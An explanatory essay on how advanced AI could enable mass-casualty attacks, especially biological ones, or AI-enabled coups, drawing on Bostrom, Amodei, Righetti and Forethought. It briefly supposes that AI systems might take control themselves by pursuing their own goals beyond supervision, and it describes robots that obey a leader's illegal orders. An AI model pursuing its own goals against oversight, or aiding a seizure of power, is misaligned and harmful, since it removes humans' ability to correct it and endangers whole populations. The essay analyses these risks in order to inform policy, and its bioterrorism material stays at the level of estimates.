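# How advanced AI could shift power towards mass destruction or lasting domination

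## What it means for a technology to shift power

Some technologies change who can do great harm and who can rule. Nuclear weapons did so in the twentieth century, and biotechnology may be doing so now. Several writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is another such technology, and that it could cause destruction on the scale of a civilisation or lead to control that nobody can undo.

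Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most of the work that matters for science, industry, war and government. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, cover a growing part of that work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The models do better at coding, where a computer can check the result, than at work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for the staff of METR, the non-profit behind these measurements, and the staff considered none of them useful.

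### Destroying and controlling

"Power" here means the ability to destroy, by killing people or wrecking what they live on at a large scale, or the ability to control, by making people obey and go on obeying. An actor can have one without the other. Somebody who releases a plague doesn't control anyone by doing so, and a government that reads every citizen's messages may rarely need to kill. A single successful attack is enough to cause mass destruction, but a ruler has to maintain control every day, and has always depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials to do so.

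Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes much the same division in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes "misuse for destruction", in which terrorists and other rogue actors use AI to do far more damage than they could alone, and "misuse for seizing power", which worries him more and would come mostly from states and other actors that are already powerful.

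Mass destruction and lasting domination both need a measure of scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one for destruction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper on whether some future invention would by default devastate the civilisation that makes it. He defines civilisational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom chose the lower bar because he was asking what would justify drastic measures such as much heavier surveillance, and he thought that even people who distrust surveillance would accept a good deal of it to prevent destruction well short of extinction.

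An event's death toll doesn't determine whether it is an existential catastrophe. A war that killed two billion people would be devastating, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A world dictatorship that never ended could count as one even though it might kill comparatively few people. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, puts "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity" beside extinction. On this view, the dictatorship is so bad because of lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. An attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be among the worst crimes in history but would fall far below both thresholds.

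### Scarce materials and scarce skill

Nuclear weapons gave a few governments enormous destructive power, and it stayed with governments mostly because the materials are hard to make. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to produce. Secrecy did much less. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war, and although spies helped, Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Yet when he wrote, more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no group outside government had ever held one. Treaties deserve part of the credit, but policing a few enrichment plants is far easier than policing the spread of knowledge.

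Biotechnology has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Organisms copy themselves, so a small sample can become a large one. The genomes of many dangerous viruses are public, and companies make DNA to order. Materials and methods keep getting cheaper and easier to obtain, and the checks on buyers are loose. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

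The remaining obstacle is skill. Much of it is tacit knowledge, such as how to handle cell cultures, which people learn by doing and which is hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo pursued biological weapons, but in 1995 it used the nerve gas sarin instead to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway. According to Amodei, neither the cult nor other well-known attackers of the period were able to make or obtain a contagious agent.

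This difference between the two technologies matters a great deal for AI, because a chatbot can't supply plutonium but can give patient, step-by-step expert advice, which is a fair substitute for at least some skill. A good part of the dispute over biological weapons is about how much of the necessary skill can be replaced by such advice and how much requires hands-on practice, which is an empirical question.

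### From Joy to Amodei

The contrast between scarce materials and spreading knowledge predates today's AI. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew it in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, at least for a time, and that chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he argued, would not need large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because a bomb goes off once while an engineered organism or a tiny robot can multiply.

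Joy's essay also raises the risk of lasting domination. It quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about a future in which machines do all the work. Kaczynski argued that if humans keep control of those machines, a tiny elite will hold that control, and everyone else will be superfluous because the elite will no longer need their labour. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought he was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning.

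Joy treated intelligent machines as one of several dangerous technologies. By 2016, AI was also seen as a technology that could help bring about the others. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky explained why the funder Open Philanthropy was about to make AI a priority. He wrote that AI could speed up the development of "one or more enormously powerful technologies", which "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions" might then use, with effects that could be permanent. His concern covered both destruction and control, but he hedged it heavily. He put the chance of AI having an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution within twenty years at 10% or more, did not think the risks applied to the systems of 2016, and warned against letting misuse dominate people's thinking about AI any more than about other powerful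 technologies.

Karnofsky said little about how the thing would actually happen. The fullest breakdown comes from a research project on the long-run effects of AI, in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a wiki page from 2024 that collects several versions of the argument. Put together, they run like this:

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them. Engineered plagues are one example, and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, is another.
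2. AI will markedly speed up the development of such technologies.
3. AI will markedly widen access to them.
4. Large projects have so far needed the labour of many people. That has held back projects which most people would refuse to join or would fight to stop, mass killing above all. AI will let large projects go ahead with very few willing people.
5. AI development therefore poses an existential risk.

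*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, lists objections to each step. If AI supplies more thinking of every sort, it should also speed up work on vaccines, detectors and other safeguards, so faster research by itself does not settle whether the world becomes more dangerous. Inventing a catastrophic technology also does not make its use highly likely, and weapons able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. The most telling objection is that the point about willing people "poses an effect, but says nothing about its strength". The other steps have much the same limitation. They give reasons to expect more risk but not how much more, so someone could accept a mild form of every premise and still think the total risk is small.

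Researchers have tried hardest to measure the premise about access. They measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than the same person could do without it. A person without AI still has textbooks and a search engine, so only help beyond what those provide counts as uplift. In a 2024 passage that AI Impacts quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than a measured uplift.

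The premise about willing people supports more than the conclusion AI Impacts draws from it, because a tyranny is also a large project that many would refuse to join. Amodei argues that present autocracies "need to have humans carry out their orders", that humans often balk at the worst of those orders, and that an autocracy run by AI would not face that limit. He quotes Joy at length and asks readers to picture "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", some 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to think about who might hire or own them. Amodei has an interest here because his company sells frontier models, though he includes AI companies on his list of actors to fear, below governments. He also concedes that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines, which could make many of his concerns moot.

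### How far the comparison with biotechnology goes

AI resembles biotechnology in that much of what matters about it is information, which is easy to copy. The clearest case is the open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that such models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. It says that they decentralise power and help safety research, but also allow misuse that nobody can monitor. A published model, like a published genome, cannot be withdrawn, because nobody can collect all the copies.

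Making a frontier model is quite different from copying one, and looks more like the nuclear case. Bengio and colleagues count hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment, and Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. AI could therefore concentrate some kinds of power in a few hands, because chips are scarce, and spread other kinds widely, because models are cheap to download.

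A more serious difference between AI and biotechnology is their range of uses. Biotechnology acts on living things, while a general-purpose AI system can perform a wide variety of tasks, so the same model might help a virologist, a hacker or a censor. This makes AI harder to restrict. A government can license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses without affecting anyone else, but the dangerous uses of a general model draw on much the same abilities as the useful ones.

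AI can also speed up research in other fields, and in AI itself. Better laboratory tools help biologists make better tools, but people still have to do the thinking. 80,000 Hours describes a loop in which AI systems take over most of the work of AI research and build better systems, which shortens the next round. Some of this is already happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the fullest outside assessment so far, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America. That figure is hard to check because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a much smaller effect would have no close parallel in biotechnology, and it would mean that whoever leads in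 AI may be able to use that lead to extend it.

AI and biotechnology also differ in how far they can replace human labour. Biotechnology adds a lot to the power to destroy but little to the power to control, because a pathogen can't read people's letters, guard a prison or run a ministry. AI could add to both, because it can replace what 80,000 Hours calls "flexible human labour". 80,000 Hours cites estimates, which it stresses are hugely uncertain, that someone with an AI able to replace one engineer might run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies at once. If such copies can also do the work of analysts, officials and (with suitable machines) soldiers, rulers will start to depend less on other people, and that dependence has limited every tyranny so far. AI Impacts records the objection that worries of this sort apply to anything that empowers human beings. This is a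 fair reply to the general claim that power is dangerous, but it is weaker against the specific claim about labour, since earlier technologies that strengthened rulers still needed large numbers of people to operate them.

### Where the power might go

People who take the argument seriously disagree about who gains power. Some think AI puts mass destruction within reach of small groups, and they care most about the premise on access. Others think AI lets a few people take control, because whoever commands enough artificial labour no longer needs most people's consent. They think AI systems could also take control themselves, because workers that nobody can fully supervise might end up pursuing their own goals.

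A further view concerns the balance between states and relies on the premise about speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a nuclear-armed state that develops a truly effective missile defence and could then launch a first strike without fear of retaliation. A leading power that expected its rivals to acquire that defence might feel pressure to strike while it still had the advantage. The danger here comes from ordinary governments, rather than terrorists or usurpers, reacting to a sudden change in what they can do to each other.

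Others disagree with all of these views. They argue that even if AI is powerful, it shifts power slowly and societies can adapt, because a new design still has to pass through laboratories, factories and institutions before it changes who can do what, and each delay gives other people time to respond.

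## The view that AI puts mass destruction within reach of small groups

Bostrom gave the most exact account of the worry about small groups in the same paper that set the threshold for civilisational devastation. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

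### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also discovered how to make a bomb from just a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and each of them could have told others. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the banned physicists to guess at the reason, and researchers abroad would have found the method anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries through constant police raids. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

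Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that an easy way to cause catastrophe could exist without anyone having triggered it by accident, because accidents explore only a tiny part of what is physically possible, while people who understand a subject can search it on purpose. Expert confidence is not a reliable guide to what is possible either. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

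The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. Stated precisely, it says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
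2. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". Under the hypothesis, civilisation might still survive a black ball if it changed one or more of these features. His own proposals for changing them, heavier surveillance and stronger world governance, are themselves disputed. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He suspects that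 many people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly view without having examined it.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into types, and the danger from small groups falls under Type-1. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilisational devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not quite count as vulnerable. If the same five people could make a disease able to kill billions in a year, it would count, because only one team would have to succeed. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years.

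In the easy-nukes world, hundreds of people might also destroy civilisation by each destroying a city. No single person could do it, since planting bombs in hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard. Bostrom says that hundreds of such attacks would almost follow from the law of large numbers, given a small but appreciable chance that any randomly chosen person would want to destroy a city, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity. Most of the later argument is about the size of that chance.

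The economist Robin Hanson, responding to a draft of the paper, doubted that the world was moving in this direction. In a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in technology were warning that guns, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but said he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could two thousand years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who had compared weapons by a standard index of lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the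 damage done by small actors.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that the world has been growing steadily more fragile. It is weaker against the hypothesis itself, which is about a threshold. In the easy-nukes story, a chart of harm by small groups would have been flat until the week Szilard's trick got out. Hanson also objects that "bad cases make bad law", an argument that doesn't depend on trends. For every extreme and unlikely scenario that supports more government, somebody can construct one that supports less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. So the hypothesis needs a specific mechanism by which a particular technology would give the wrong people the ability to cause mass destruction.

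### Motive and ability

Amodei argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and such a person rarely wants to kill strangers. The "disturbed loner" who does want to can carry out a school shooting but lacks the skill and patience for anything worse. Amodei argues that advanced AI would break this correlation by giving the loner the expert's abilities. He thinks biology is the most frightening case, and expects the same reasoning to hold wherever great destruction is possible but takes skill.

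Amodei names three exceptions, people or groups who had unusual ability and still meant to kill. Theodore Kaczynski was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the American biodefence programme, is the suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had money, followers and trained scientists. One of the scientists, Seiichi Endo, had studied virology at Kyoto University and, according to Amodei, tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola.

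The three cases fit Amodei's argument to different degrees. Kaczynski had great ability but not in biology, so an AI biology tutor might have made him more dangerous. Aum had the motive but lacked the skill, both in the laboratory and outside it. David Manheim, who studies such risks, told the magazine Transformer that the cult never worked out how and where to release its sarin. A better-planned attack could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). Ivins fits the argument least well. If the FBI was right about him, he already had the training that AI is supposed to supply, yet his letters killed five people. His case suggests that someone with both motive and skill may still not be trying to kill large numbers of people.

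There is also evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and the wish to kill. Amodei replies in a footnote that if a successful attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be able, however rare the wish to kill is among able people in general. He predicts that if attacks come to require less skill, less able people will start to carry them out, as they already do with crimes that take little skill. The reply is logically sound, but it means that the record of successful attacks can't confirm his claim either. Testing it would require knowing about all the people who wanted to attack and never began.

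Some specialists think the correlation runs the other way. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research institute GovAI, estimates that in a given year about 0.3 per million people with laboratory doctorates in biology would try to make a virus to cause an epidemic. That is ten times the rate for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Biologists are more aware that the option exists, and people are more likely to start something they expect to finish. Someone who thinks a project will take three months with a 20% chance of success is more likely to try it than someone who thinks it will take a year with a 1% chance.

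If experts make more attempts because they expect to finish, AI that improved an amateur's prospects would give the amateur the same reason to try. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate of attempts among non-experts in the scenario with capable AI.

### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on these questions. Suppose that one person in ten million is willing to attempt a mass-casualty attack in a given year, and that 30,000 people are capable of a serious attempt. On average, 0.003 people a year would be both willing and capable, or about one every 330 years. If AI raised the number of capable people to 30 million and the rate of willingness stayed the same, there would be three such people every year.

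A rate of one in ten million is not absurd. Righetti calculates that publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents have run at about that level, with 32 cases over roughly 400 million person-years. He thinks the wish to start an epidemic is considerably rarer, but also under-recorded. The rise from 30,000 capable people to 30 million is simply assumed in the example, and the thousandfold rise in danger follows from that assumption.

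Above all, the example assumes that motive and ability are independent, so that experts are as likely to be willing as everyone else. The table drops that assumption by varying the rate among the original 30,000 while keeping the newcomers' rate at one in ten million.

| Willingness of the original experts | Willing and capable per year, before AI | Willing and capable per year, after AI |
|---|---|---|
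| Ten times lower than the newcomers' | 0.0003 | about 3 |
| The same | 0.003 | about 3 |
| Ten times higher than the newcomers' | 0.03 | about 3 |

The danger after AI is nearly the same under either view, because the newcomers far outnumber the experts. The views differ on the danger before AI, and therefore on what the past can teach us. If Amodei is right, there have been so few attacks because the few people able to attack were of good character, and the record is little evidence of what everyone else would do. If Righetti is right, the record comes from the group more willing to attack, which makes it more reassuring. In both cases, the danger after AI depends on how willing the newcomers are to attack, which nobody has observed because they have never had the ability.

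Righetti's own estimates, which use researched numbers instead of stipulated ones, show a much smaller jump. He estimates that about 89,000 people could now make a known virus and get past the practical obstacles to doing so. He then supposes that an AI system lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates do the laboratory work and also helps with planning, which raises the number of capable people to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, before any safeguards. If those yearly rates held for thirty years, the total chance would rise from about 4% to about 27%.

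The number of capable people in this estimate grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, mostly because the newly capable people are less inclined to try. Righetti's range for the higher figure is very wide, from 0.15% to almost 13% a year. The subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the study gave a somewhat lower middle estimate of 0.6%.

### Would anybody try?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone else raise, is that very few attackers may use a model even if it could help them. A contagious disease could infect the person who releases it, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at particular victims. An attack would also take months of work, even with an AI giving directions at each stage, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience.

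The record of terrorism supports this objection. Righetti notes that most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, because they want attention for a cause and can get it much more easily with bombs and assassinations. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and the Covid-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have changed their minds. Skilled people have mostly avoided mass-casualty attacks too. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer points out, yet the anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

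Righetti roughly estimated how long would-be biological attackers would persist, based on how long past attackers had spent preparing, mainly for bombings and shootings, and on what experts and forecasters expected of biological attackers. He concluded that the number still at work falls by about half each time the required effort doubles. Of the people willing to put in one month, around 32% would last three months, 8% a year and 4% two years. Among science graduates without laboratory training, most of the present chance of success comes from the few who would last a year or more. An AI system that only made a year's work more likely to succeed would therefore not help most would-be attackers, who would give up sooner. To make many more people capable of an attack, it would have to bring success within three to six months.

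Amodei calls low motivation "very flimsy protection to rely on". Patterns of murder can change for no obvious reason. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters later, and no new technology caused the change. He also says that some terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, are neither disturbed nor impatient. Righetti adds that al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of that plan because of its scale and complexity, and that doomsday cults and a few extreme ideologies do favour killing indiscriminately. Amodei would still bet against an attack coming as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he fears the risk accumulating across millions of people over several years.

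*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits, and holds that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available. By its own account, the post relies on "vibes and heuristics". The historical record can't settle the matter. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with relevant laboratory doctorates in biology. If one in ten million people became a willing attacker each year, that group would produce one about every 67 years, so 25 years without an attack would be expected at that rate and also at a rate a hundred times lower. Among 30 million capable people, the same two rates would produce three willing attackers a year or one every 33 years. The objection that few people have the motive may therefore be correct about the past and still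 leave most of the uncertainty in place. It is a reason to think the danger is smaller than a count of capable people suggests, but no one knows how much smaller.

### From starting to succeeding

Someone willing and able to make a serious attempt is still far from carrying out an attack, because the project has many stages and failure at any one of them ends it. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are seven stages and an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each. The chance of passing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 8%, so a modest improvement at every stage makes success about ten times as likely. With the three willing and capable people a year from the earlier example, the expected rate of successful attacks rises from about one every 43 years to about one every four years.

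This calculation treats the steps as independent, and they probably aren't. Righetti remarks that a surgeon who has done ten operations well is likely to do the eleventh well. Similarly, an attacker who has managed the hard early stages is probably more capable or determined than average. Multiplying average success rates therefore makes the whole chain look harder than it is for the people who get furthest. The calculation also gives the attacker only one try at each step. With two tries, a 50% chance of success at each step becomes 75%, and the chance of completing every step rises from 0.8% to 13%. But repeated tries take time and money and make secrecy harder to keep, and they don't always help, as Aum's failures with biological agents show.

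Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to ask whether the many actors with few resources pose a larger biological risk than the few with great resources. Their model assumes that power, meaning roughly skill and resources, follows a power law, so that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. It also assumes that an actor's chance of success at each independent step follows an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the very weak to close to certainty for the very strong. If an attack happens in this model, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors "can quickly overtake more powerful actors" as the likely source.

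Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose amateurs outnumber professionals ten to one, and an amateur succeeds at each step half the time and a professional nine times in ten. Over seven steps, a professional succeeds 48% of the time and an amateur 0.8%, so professionals account for about six successes to every one by an amateur. Over two steps, the figures are 81% and 25%, and amateurs account for about three successes to every one by a professional. The balance shifts because the shorter chain filters out fewer amateurs, even though nobody has become more skilled or more malicious.

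For destruction, Amodei most fears the most numerous actors, because people with little power can still destroy if destroying is much easier than defending. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the most numerous actors are the greatest danger only when the chain of steps is short or the steps are easy. An AI system that gives good advice at every stage makes each step easier, and one that carries out whole stages for the user also shortens the chain. Both changes shift the danger towards amateurs, although professionals gain from AI too, and at first may gain more in absolute terms because they start closer to success.

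Sceptics can also use this model, because when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds. If one step has a 1% success rate, the whole chain can't do better than 1%, however much AI helps with the rest. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that there is such a step for any new biological agent meant to cause a global catastrophe. In Montague's view, the developer must learn how the agent behaves in the outside world, which requires a large, slow and expensive programme and can't be done by reasoning alone. Montague concludes that only well-resourced actors who deliberately set out to do harm could succeed, and that governments should look for the large traces such programmes leave instead of trying to control large numbers of amateurs.

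If Montague is right, AI advice would widen access to smaller attacks but do little to widen access to the largest. His argument is weaker for existing diseases, because natural outbreaks have already shown how they behave. He replies that most of these are easier to find in the wild than to make, and that doctors would recognise a known disease and know how to fight it. That would help to contain an outbreak, but a great many people could still die first. The trials of uplift have begun to examine which step is hardest for a novice and whether AI helps with it.

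### From a terrible attack to civilisational devastation

Even a successful attack might fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes hold is 2.5 million deaths, and the upper end of the range is 10 million. Even 10 million deaths, though many times more than any terrorist attack has caused, would be less than a hundredth of the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition. A 1% yearly chance of such an attack would therefore be dangerous without making the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

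A rough extrapolation from history gives a similar answer. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that the death tolls of past chemical and biological attacks follow a power law, in which attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. Extended far beyond the data, this rule gives an attack about one chance in 70,000 of killing more than five billion people. For Bostrom's figure of 1.2 billion, the chance would be about one in 35,000. The paper calls the method naive, and the method assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones, which Amodei denies.

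The small-groups view therefore needs a further assumption to support a conclusion about civilisation as a whole. It could assume a great many attacks, as in the easy-nukes story, or a biological agent much worse than any now known. Amodei suggests "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all existing life, which might spread unchecked because nothing could digest them. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating it. According to the report published with their letter, mirror bacteria could plausibly be created within one to a few decades. Amodei calls such risks obscure and says that only AI far more capable than the models of early 2026 might shorten that time.

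Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* surveys ways people could use AI to bring about an existential catastrophe. It includes a future in which cheap, powerful weapons spread so widely that the world is permanently vulnerable. Martin still ranks war between states as the bigger threat, based on what he describes as initial intuition and judgement. New technologies have often proved destructive during wars, and it is much easier to trace how a great-power war could lead to massive destruction than how a lone attacker could cause it.

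## The view that AI lets a few people, or AI systems themselves, take control

Few people want to kill millions of strangers, but many want more power, and some of them already run governments or large companies. Tom Davidson, who studies coups at the research institute Forethought, draws this contrast in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He ranks a seizure of power by people using AI as more important than AI-assisted bioterrorism and second only to a takeover by AI systems themselves, though he says he hasn't compared it with bioterrorism in depth. The wish for power is common, but most ambitious people haven't become dictators, in large part because they couldn't do it without help.

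### Why rulers need other people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that this spreads power through a society even if nobody votes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak a plan, and workers can strike.

In practice this check is unreliable. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds by changing what soldiers expect each other to do. Hardly any soldiers want to fight their own side, so most back whichever side seems likely to win. The plotters occupy a few important buildings and announce over the radio that the generals support them, and if nobody objects, soldiers start to believe them. So a minority can defeat a majority whose members don't realize that most others also oppose the coup.

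A coup can therefore succeed with very few active supporters. Forethought's examples include the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Popular support at the polls also offers little protection against an army. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that Chilean president Salvador Allende's governing coalition won 44% of the vote in March 1973, up from 36% in 1970. The military overthrew him six months later.

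Established democracies rarely suffer military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. They are less secure against an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually weakens the courts and the legislature. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. A leader who tries this has to hold a coalition together, so he needs to give its members reasons they can accept for each step. Even a ruler who has taken power can fail if too few people will work with him. Davidson says a military government in Ghana met so much discontent that it gave way to a more democratic one.

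Advanced AI could weaken the check at each of these points by doing the work of people who might refuse. This idea predates the current generation of models. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government, and described such scenarios as a more likely threat than a Hollywood-style war between machines and humanity.

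### How large an AI workforce could be

*AI-Enabled Coups* is the most detailed version of the argument. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group that relies on advanced AI. The report, published in April 2025, considers systems that surpass top human experts at the skills a coup requires, such as weapons design, planning and hacking. Its authors say such systems would have to be much more advanced than those that existed at the time.

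By 2030, they estimate, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, which would do as much work as 5 million to 50 billion people. They assume that the AI gets as much useful thinking out of each calculation as a human brain does. Their figures for the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Both ends of the range for workers imply the same total computing, about 10²³ calculations a second, so the ten-thousandfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about how much computing a brain does. They also multiply the number of copies by about five, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year while the average American works around 1,800.

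The width of this range matters to the argument. About 20 million people worldwide work full-time, or the equivalent, in research and development. Fifty billion AI workers would outnumber them 2,500 to one, but five million would be only a quarter of their number. The paper says that a single project could put far more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now. At the low end of the range, that claim depends heavily on each copy being much more skilled than a person, which the paper suggests could multiply its output by another ten or more. The copies might also think faster. A copy that ran at ten times human speed and didn't sleep would do a month of human thinking in a day. But a company with a fixed amount of computing can run fewer copies if each one thinks faster, so extra speed would mostly make each copy finish its work sooner, rather than increase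 the total amount of work done.

AI would also need robot bodies to do soldiering and manual work. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also says that building robots that can match people at every task would require significant technological progress.

### Three paths to a seizure of power

The report's most direct path begins with an AI workforce loyal to one leader, meaning only that the systems put that person's instructions ahead of everything else. Suppose tension with a rival power is rising and the army is buying robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody wants to delay the purchase. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict,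 so the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders.

In Davidson's scenario, the president may take control without a battle. He ignores one limit on his power and then another. Robots send protesters home, probably without shooting many of them. Officials who object lose their jobs or go to jail, and it gradually becomes clear that nobody can stop him. He doesn't need a brilliant AI adviser, because the plan is obvious, and he may not need the whole army. Davidson thinks controlling 10% of the robots could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, much as ten soldiers were once enough in Ghana.

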